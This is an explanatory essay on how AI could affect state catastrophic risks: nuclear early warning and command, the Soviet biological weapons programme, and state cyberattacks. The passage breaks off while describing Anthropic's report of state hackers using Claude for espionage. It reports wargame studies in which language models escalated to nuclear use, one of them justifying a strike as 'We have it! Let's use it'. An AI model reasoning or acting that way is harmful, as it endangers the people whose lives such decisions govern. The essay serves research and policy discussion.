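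The alarm came at one of the tensest points of the Cold War. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders feared could reach Moscow in under ten minutes, and the KGB was looking for signs of a surprise attack.

When people fear an attack, they are more likely to believe an alarm, even if the warning system is no more accurate than before. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If commanders put the chance of an attack on any given night at 1 in 100,000, they should think an alarm is about 1% likely to be real. If a crisis convinces them that the chance is 1 in 100, that figure should rise to about 91%.

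### What Petrov's decision proves

Petrov caught the warning system's error by using knowledge that was not built into it, but this does not prove that he prevented a war. He could not launch missiles himself, and the generals and politicians above him might have waited for radar confirmation or doubted the report. His is also a single case, and historians can study only the false alarms that did not end in nuclear war.

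American officers have caught similar errors. In November 1979 a training scenario got into live warning computers, which displayed a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false warning. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack.

But people also make fatal mistakes without AI. Soviet officers mistook the Korean airliner for a spy plane less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was diving towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing. As with the target lists in Gaza, keeping a person in the decision helps mainly when that person has time to check other evidence.

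### From a satellite to a launch order

Nuclear command has four stages. The United States is modernising its system, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early warning is already partly automated. Most other uses of AI in the table are possible but unconfirmed, because governments disclose little about what they have installed.

| Stage | What happens | What AI does or could do |
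|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track the missiles | Detect and track launches, combine sensors, filter out false signals |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | Compare sources, summarise intelligence, estimate what the enemy intends |
| Decision | A leader chooses whether and how to respond | Draft or rank the options |
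| Transmission | Commanders send coded orders to the crews who launch the weapons | Route messages around damaged links or, at the extreme, send the order automatically |

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. After the warning and assessment stages, an American president might have six to ten minutes to decide how to respond. The president can order a launch without the consent of Congress, a court or any other official. Even a democracy places very little constraint on this decision, so the quality of the warning and assessment matters a great deal.

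The Soviet Union came close to automating the transmission of launch orders. Its Perimeter system, in service from 1985, could send them after a strike had killed the leadership, but its designers left the final choice to a few officers in a bunker. Such a system can make leaders less hasty, because they know that their forces can retaliate even if they wait. It can also serve as a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, because an opponent facing an automated system cannot hope that a leader will lose their nerve. If they are right, a frightened government has a reason to remove from the launch decision the person who might recognise a false alarm.

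AI could also guide the weapons themselves. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, according to a 2025 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

### How AI could lead to nuclear use

An AI system could report an attack that is not happening. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train it on, so they must use missile tests and simulations. The system may then fail on something nobody thought to simulate, as the Soviet satellites did. An enemy or a third party could also tamper with its data. A forged video of a president announcing a strike could make officers more willing to believe an ambiguous radar signal.

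AI could also leave leaders less time to decide, even though software that cuts an assessment from five minutes to one can give them four more. If both armies use AI to fight a conventional war faster, the situation may change before anyone has understood it. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations from decision-support systems may also push leaders towards acting. Kahn and colleagues think training can reduce automation bias, but even a well-trained officer needs time to look at other evidence.

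A third danger is that AI becomes good at finding hidden missiles. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines and trucks so that some would survive a first strike and could be fired in return. Suppose a country hides 50 launchers, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.5%. If AI raises the attacker's success rate to 99%, the chance that none survives rises to about 60%. This assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, but a single software flaw could make the attacker miss every launcher.

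A country with nuclear launchers cannot know how well its rival's software works, so it may plan to fire as soon as it detects an attack. This security dilemma makes a false alarm more dangerous, even if the rival never planned to strike. Fear of a rival's software could also lead a state to attack the rival's AI projects.

A conventional war can damage nuclear forces by accident, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either. SIPRI gives the example of a state using AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of weapons. The attacker may only want to disrupt conventional operations, but the victim may think its nuclear deterrent is under attack.

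States have already taken risks of this kind. In June 2025, Ukraine used hidden drones to attack Russian bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, although India denied hitting a suspected storage site. Neither Russia nor Pakistan responded with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that leaders can tell a limited attack from an attempt to disarm them, but an AI-planned campaign that hit dozens of such sites in an hour would be harder to interpret.

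### What language models do in war games

In a nuclear crisis, a language model is more likely to give advice than orders. Researchers have tested what models might recommend by putting them in charge of fictional countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, in which copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios, and all five tended to escalate. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5 took about one nuclear action per run, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training justified one of its attacks with "We have it! Let's use it" and took about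 20 nuclear actions per run.

All of these models are long obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. Its most lasting result is probably the gap between the two versions of GPT-4, which suggests that safety training made a large difference.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 games. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from its announcement. The models had 30 possible actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

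Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure seems to count every choice from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two options that only threaten a larger attack, so the share of games with an actual strike may be lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them.

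GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. But the deadline games also had different and often more frightening scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The game's rules make these results less alarming than they sound. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities gained little unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. In one scenario, the players were told that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". Under rules like these, a model's refusal to make concessions may simply be a strategy for winning.

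### Are people any more careful?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The game began with a standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. By the second of its two moves, an American AI weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia's crew. The game had no nuclear options, so it tests escalation in general.

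The models and the experts chose many of the same actions. GPT-3.5 took 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine. Of the expert teams that began with de-escalatory actions, 65% became aggressive in the second move, compared with 73% to 86% for the models, though the uncertainty ranges for the experts and GPT-4 overlap.

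The models were much worse at imitating a group of people who disagree. Their simulated advisers rarely argued, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Telling the models that every member of a team was a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to their choices. Anyone who used such a simulation to predict a rival government's behavior could get a confident answer that didn't reflect who was in charge.

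### Threats are common, strikes are rare

The results of the largest test so far are more reassuring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in between 8% and 22%, depending on the model.

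The answers were also unstable. The researchers put each question to each model five times, and on crisis questions all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect the two countries' real policies rather than bias. The study had no human comparison group, and some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which develops AI for the American military.

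The language a model reasons in can change its choice. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent in the last round of a game. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Four of the nine models launched in at least 83% of runs in every situation and language tested. But launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the models were told that their leaders expected them to win.

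### Why the games may mislead

GPT-5.2 was tested in all three 2026 experiments. It launched in at least 93% of runs in Touchent's game, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, and was cautious or ruthless in Payne's depending on the scenario. These results vary too much for any one of them to represent the model's general approach to nuclear war.

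Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 30 decisions per game. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, each independent of the others, about 45% of games that long would include a nuclear strike. A low rate per decision can therefore become a high rate per crisis if nobody stops the model, although a real adviser's recommendation does not by itself launch a missile.

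A real leader can reject advice, telephone an opponent or wait for more information. The leader also has a family and a country to lose, whereas a model in a game can lose only points. Governments would probably give an AI military adviser secret intelligence, special instructions and extra training, any of which could make it behave differently from a public chatbot. The models in these experiments are also older than the best now available.

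These differences do not mean that AI advice would be safe in a real crisis. People can take more risks in a war game than they would in government, but a frightened leader may also be less careful than an expert in a seminar room. The experiments are most useful as a warning about reliability. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one attempt and restraint on the next, staff who ask it only once will not see the inconsistency.

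A model could also do harm without recommending a strike. If it lists three military options and leaves out a private offer to negotiate, the president may never consider the offer. Kimball worries about this kind of computer-generated list. Such a list seems a more realistic danger than a chatbot that tries to start a nuclear war, especially when the president has only a few minutes to read.

### Why deterrence may hold

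No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite false alarms and several serious crises. The basic reason to hold back is fear of retaliation, which AI does not easily remove. Submarines are very hard to find in the open ocean, and one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Even an attacker who believed AI had found 95% of a rival's weapons would have to fear the rest.

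The long peace is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Going 81 years without a nuclear war is statistically compatible with a constant yearly risk of up to about 3.6%. Payne also points out that we can observe only the crises in which leaders stepped back.

AI could make warning systems more reliable. Software that checked satellite images against the sun's position and data from several other sensors might have rejected the 1983 alarm within seconds. Agahi expects advances in AI to improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

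But a better system makes each remaining false alarm more convincing. If the system in the earlier example had a tenth as many false alarms, a peacetime alarm would be about 9% likely to be real instead of 1%, and officers would be right to take it more seriously. The total risk would still fall unless they became ten times as likely to act on a false alarm. That is a good reason to use AI to check warnings, but a much weaker reason to let it suggest how to respond. The case for using it to check warnings holds only if officers can still see the original sensor data and some of the sensors do not depend on the same software.

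### Promises of human control

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the same principle. This was the United States and China's first joint statement of it, and a rare agreement between them on military AI. The American defence act for 2025 also says AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

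More nuclear-armed states have since made the promise. SIPRI counted just over half of the nine in June 2025, and Jensen and colleagues counted seven by August 2026, all except Israel and North Korea.

The Lima statement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one of the four stages of nuclear command. Petrov worked on warning and assessment, which the statement does not cover. A government could replace him with software, give its leader the software's assessment and six minutes to respond, and still say that a human had made the decision. The statement also provides for no inspections and does not cover AI in conventional weapons that might hit nuclear forces.

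Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of their most powerful weapons, so the promise is believable as far as it goes, but governments gave up little by making it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) was still calling for agreements that would turn the principle into practical safeguards.

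New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts meeting in Rome called on governments to prevent reckless uses of AI in nuclear operations. Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, Kimball urged them to begin talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

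Kimball wants the nuclear states to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations and to allow independent audits. He also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. Audits would be at least as hard to negotiate as inspections of drone software, for the same reason. Governments could more easily exchange general descriptions of the tasks they will never automate, starting with assessment.

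His proposal to move away from plans for a prompt counterattack would probably help more, and it would help whether or not AI caused the alarm. A country prepared to absorb a first strike before responding can wait to find out whether an alarm is false. It can do this safely only if it trusts its submarines and its leaders to survive, and AI that is good at finding hidden missiles would undermine that trust.

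## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons provide for no inspections, and neither did the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention while greatly expanding its biological weapons programme, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated of its kind. The programme predates modern AI, and its worst known accident killed about 70 people. But it shows what a state needed to break such a ban in secret for 20 years, and therefore what AI might make easier.

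### Size and cover

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a much larger programme to between 1969 and 1971. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology organisation but answered to a directorate of the Ministry of Defence. The cover was convincing because the country had a large civilian industry making medicines and food supplements, which required many of the same skills and much of the same equipment as weapons research.

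*Biohazard*, a memoir by Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, Ken Alibek, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Estimates of the programme's total staff run as high as 60,000, though only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1989, revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

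The treaty provided no way to expose the programme sooner. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Soviet authorities classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, left most military decisions to the generals. As a result, very few people with the power to object knew what the programme involved.

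### What Soviet leaders believed

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the army destroy its stocks, but the Soviet government seemed unimpressed. In August 1972 its health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they had to do the same.

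Some of the evidence was misleading. In 1970 an American army journal ran a lead article on weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. A similar article in a Soviet journal would usually have meant that the government approved of it. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a secret American programme. If so, the United States helped to create the Soviet threat.

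But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had stopped. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to get money for new weapons. Scientists wanted funding too. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted his country to catch up in genetics, and reportedly said that nobody would fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may not be authentic, but many former colleagues credited him with persuading the leadership.

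The Soviet Union also had real enemies. It fought Chinese troops on its border in 1969, and its generals thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. The case therefore supports the claim that fear and weak constraints are dangerous together, although people who stood to gain supplied part of the fear. It is unclear how much they supplied, because the official records remain secret and the scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed did not have the clearance to know how their leaders had decided.

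### The leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. Staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The best-documented death toll is 66, though witnesses put it at about 105 and one article suggested a thousand.

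The government blamed contaminated meat. Posters warned people about sick animals, and officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks. A Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany broke the story, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The Soviet state news agency replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the evidence for the CIA. He doubted that a leak was to blame, because American intelligence relied mostly on second-hand reports and its claim that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain" in south-east Asia was being discredited. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present the meat story in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*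 (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how he changed his mind after Russia let him investigate on site.

### How outside scientists found the cause

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson's team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. In 1992 and 1993 they used a government list of families due compensation, copied names from gravestones, and interviewed survivors and relatives about where the victims had been in early April. Russian pathologists supplied notes on 42 autopsies. The notes showed that the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them, which was hard to reconcile with the meat story.

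Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where and when the anthrax had been released. They knew the homes and workplaces of 66 patients, some of whom had survived. Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended military classes in a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

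The date came from the cases of five men who neither lived nor worked in the strip but had attended military reserve classes that began on 2 April at an army base inside it. Patients began to fall ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, and it rarely did so again that month.

This is strong evidence because the deaths, the reservists' timetable and the weather records are independent evidence for the same place and day. It does not show what the laboratory had been doing. Meselson's estimate of the amount released was small enough that the laboratory could have been doing defensive research, but American weapons experts thought the estimate far too low, and Alibek said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

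Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, admitted as Russia's president in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The defence establishment continued to deny it. In 1998 General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, though the government's compensation list included five people who lived in Compound 19. He also said that, based on his computer analysis, sabotage was the more likely cause.

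### What secrecy did to safety

The military did not tell local health officials what had escaped. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says doctors might have saved more people if they had known. The dates of death support this. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, nine days after the leak. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, and at least 41 more died later. If doctors had known on 2 April, they could have given antibiotics to people in the strip before most of them felt ill.

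In an earlier accident, in 1937, a scientist at a secret military institute unknowingly caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two people. All three died, but the city's health authorities acted quickly and stopped the disease from spreading further. Even a very secretive state could contain an accident when its doctors knew what they were treating.

The Soviet leadership's lesson from Sverdlovsk was mainly about concealment. It moved anthrax production to an isolated town in Kazakhstan and continued it there. According to PBS, Alibek thought that a different wind in 1979 could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. That estimate seems too high, because about 2% of the workers in the worst-hit workshop fell ill, and the same rate across the whole city would have meant about 24,000 cases. Even that many cases would have made it one of the worst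 industrial disasters in history.

Secrecy about such laboratories continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 2026 an employee of a Russian plague research institute died, and officials gave conflicting accounts of how it happened, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The conflicting accounts make it harder to rule out that the institute was working on weapons, though they do not show that it was.

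### What AI would change for a state

Unlike the amateurs considered in most research on AI and biological weapons, a state already has experts, laboratories and legal ways to buy supplies. AI would mainly let it work faster and with fewer people.

In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, because the country's leaders had backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko until 1964 and suppressed genetics. The state had to found institutes and train a generation of scientists. A government that lacked this expertise today could get much of it from an AI model. AI could also help its scientists choose which ideas to test, so that they wasted less time on failures.

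A programme that needed fewer people would be easier to hide. Suppose each scientist has a 1-in-1,000 chance of revealing the programme over its lifetime, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reveals it is about 86% with 2,000 scientists and about 10% with 100. The West learned the true size of the Soviet programme from defectors, so reducing the number of people who could reveal a programme may be AI's most important effect. Drug companies and hospitals also use AI for biology, which gives a weapons programme a cover as good as Biopreparat's.

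A biological weapons programme that used AI would still need secure buildings, equipment and tests, all of which leave traces. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could help investigators find those traces by monitoring purchases, laboratory activity and scientific papers.

### What tests of AI have found

By 2025 AI models knew more than many specialists about solving laboratory problems. In a test of practical virology published that April, OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, compared with 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities, though answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work.

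Experiments with people have given mixed results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that participants who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by participants who had only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model would give novices dangerous help, and it introduced stricter safeguards. But when the research group Active Site gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks, about 5% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

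A trial with experts is more relevant to states. In November 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 helped experts meaningfully more than the company's earlier models had, but the experts' plans still contained errors that would have made them fail. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the failures are less reassuring now.

None of these experiments measured uplift to a government programme. A company does not know what a secret laboratory can already do, so it has no baseline for measuring what its model would add. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the capabilities of both hostile states and other groups, but it gives no test results on this point.

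### Where AI developers draw the line

AI developers have set their thresholds for extra safeguards mainly with novices in mind. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, which would cover a state's scientists without naming them.

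Anthropic's 2025 policy set its upper threshold for such weapons at a model that could substantially help a "moderately resourced" state programme with expert teams of its own. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached this threshold, but warned that ruling this out might soon be difficult or impossible.

The safeguards work better against amateurs than against governments. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious questions and close accounts. But a government could steal the model, adapt one that anyone can download, or order a company under its control to remove the restrictions. *Converging Risks* recommends independent review and audit logs for high-risk uses of AI in designing biology. These would be most useful where a government still allows outsiders to check its laboratories.

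### Why states hold back

Japan's army used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, but such use by states has been very rare, partly because disease can spread back to the attacker. Former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas that planners would have had to avoid contagious diseases in a war with China, because these could easily have crossed into neighbouring countries.

Commanders also doubt that such weapons are worth having, because their effects are slow and depend on the weather. At Sverdlovsk, some victims became ill more than a month after the leak, which would be too late for a general who needed to take a town within a week. In the late 1960s, some Soviet officers wanted to give up biological weapons because the country had nuclear ones. A secret weapon also cannot deter an enemy, and the Soviet Union could not reveal its biological weapons without admitting that it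 had broken the treaty.

Fear of retaliation is probably the strongest restraint. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by 1991 but did not use them, even as it lost the Gulf War to a nuclear-armed coalition. AI could weaken some of these restraints, for instance by helping a state protect its own population in advance.

Retaliation threatens leaders less if they expect their government to fall and think they will die or go to prison anyway. Long-term damage to their country may also matter less to them than surviving the month. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet Union might have used biological weapons in a conventional war that was going badly. Its reasoning would then have resembled that of the governments in Downes's study, which targeted civilians when they feared losing a war.

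Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite a ban and a general view that they have little military use (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). Syria's government used them repeatedly during its civil war against people in rebel-held areas, who could not respond in kind. Iraq's restraint in 1991 suggests that a losing regime may hold back if it fears something worse than defeat.

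A failing state can also lose control of its weapons programme. Unpaid scientists may sell their skills, and thieves may take its stocks, much as hackers have stolen and leaked governments' cyber tools.

### Who stands accused now

The State Department (2025) discusses four countries in the biological section of its latest available arms control compliance report, and its charges against them differ in strength.

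| Country | American charge | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Denies it, and accuses the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | Denies having biological weapons |
| China | Does research with possible military uses and has not fully disclosed its past work | Says it obeys the treaty, and accuses the United States of blocking verification |
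| Iran | Does research that raises doubts about its intentions | Denies seeking weapons of mass destruction |

The charge against North Korea is among the firmest. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the report as finding a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also says China's military is using AI in biological research that could have military applications. This is the most direct official link between AI and a possible state weapons programme, but armies also study disease to protect their troops, and the public evidence cannot show whether this research is meant for weapons or for protection.

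Russia made its own accusation at the Security Council in 2022, alleging a biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Only China joined it in voting for an investigation, and UN officials said they knew of no such programme. Russian state media have kept repeating the accusation, as in Sputnik's *US' Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026). Such claims could persuade Russian scientists that they are only keeping up with the other side, as the KGB's briefings were meant to in the 1970s.

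### Talks on verification

States spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspections would miss determined cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. The first objection has some force, since a laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. But inspections would be useful even without certainty, because a state hiding a programme from inspectors must work more slowly and avoid its best sites.

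Member states set up a working group in 2022 to consider verification again. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, any country can block an agreement. On 7 December 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the group that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). He also said the treaty still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

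In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the treaty, but he gave few details. Software could plausibly compare a country's purchases, publications and satellite images to identify a laboratory that deserves a closer look, but the treaty gives inspectors no right to enter it.

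## State cyberattacks, from WannaCry to AI agents

Attack software is easier to steal than germs, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. In 2017 North Korea and Russia each used a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the damage reached hospitals and companies that neither government seems to have specifically targeted. As far as anyone knows, cyberattacks have killed very few people, so these cases fall far short of catastrophe.

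### A tool the NSA lost

The NSA found a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, and built a tool called EternalBlue to break into computers through it. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, and one compared it to "fishing with dynamite". A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained EternalBlue, and nobody has publicly established how. The NSA apparently warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

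On 12 May 2017, software known as WannaCry began locking files and demanding a ransom. It used the EternalBlue exploit to spread between computers without anyone opening an infected email. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $4 billion.

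WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not its specific target. It locked 34 of the trusts out of their devices. Others shut down their email as a precaution and went back to pen and paper. Five emergency departments diverted patients, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack could have gone on much longer if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the software that evening.

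Every infected NHS organisation was running Windows without the patch, or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. The NHS's technology body had sent urgent alerts in March and April, but it could not order hospitals to act. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Saira Ghafur and colleagues found in 2019 that deaths had not risen at the infected hospitals, though they called mortality a crude measure of harm.

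NotPetya followed on 27 June, and Western governments blamed Russia's military intelligence service. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It also stole passwords as it spread, so one computer without Microsoft's patch could expose a whole network of patched ones.

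NotPetya soon spread from Ukraine to the home networks of foreign companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 machines, a hospital group in Pennsylvania postponed operations, and even Russia's state oil company reported an attack. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion (Andy Greenberg, *Sandworm*, 2019). Much of the cost of Russia's attack on Ukraine, a country it was already fighting, fell on countries with which it was at peace.

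### Keep the flaw or report it

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can use it to read an enemy's plans, or it can tell the software's maker, who will repair it for everyone, including the enemy. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the agency's own country exposed, because its hospitals run the same software. A government that feels threatened still has good reason to keep the secret. The agency sees what it learns from spying every day, while the harm from a leak is uncertain and would fall mostly on strangers.

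In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the rules for this process six months after WannaCry. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies considers how many people use the software, how much damage the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and what spies could learn by exploiting it. If the members disagree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret.

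This is a weak check because the NSA runs the board's secretariat, no court or legislator has a vote, and a contract with a private seller can keep a flaw out of the process altogether. The US government reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept. China's system favours attack more than the US system does. Since 2021 China has required its companies to report new flaws to the government within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council traced how those reports reach the Ministry of State Security.

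Whether an agency should keep a secret flaw or report it depends heavily on how soon someone else will find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years has about a 25% chance of being discovered by someone else. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would be 97%. Fewer of the flaws that agencies keep would then stay secret, and more hospitals would be exposed to attack, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws. An agency that did keep one would also have a reason to use it quickly.

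### What Claude did for Chinese hackers

People had to write WannaCry, but it then spread on its own. A spying campaign also needs people to explore each victim's network and decide what to steal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who handed most of that work to Claude. The company detected them in mid-September 2025 and judged them to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. They had attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

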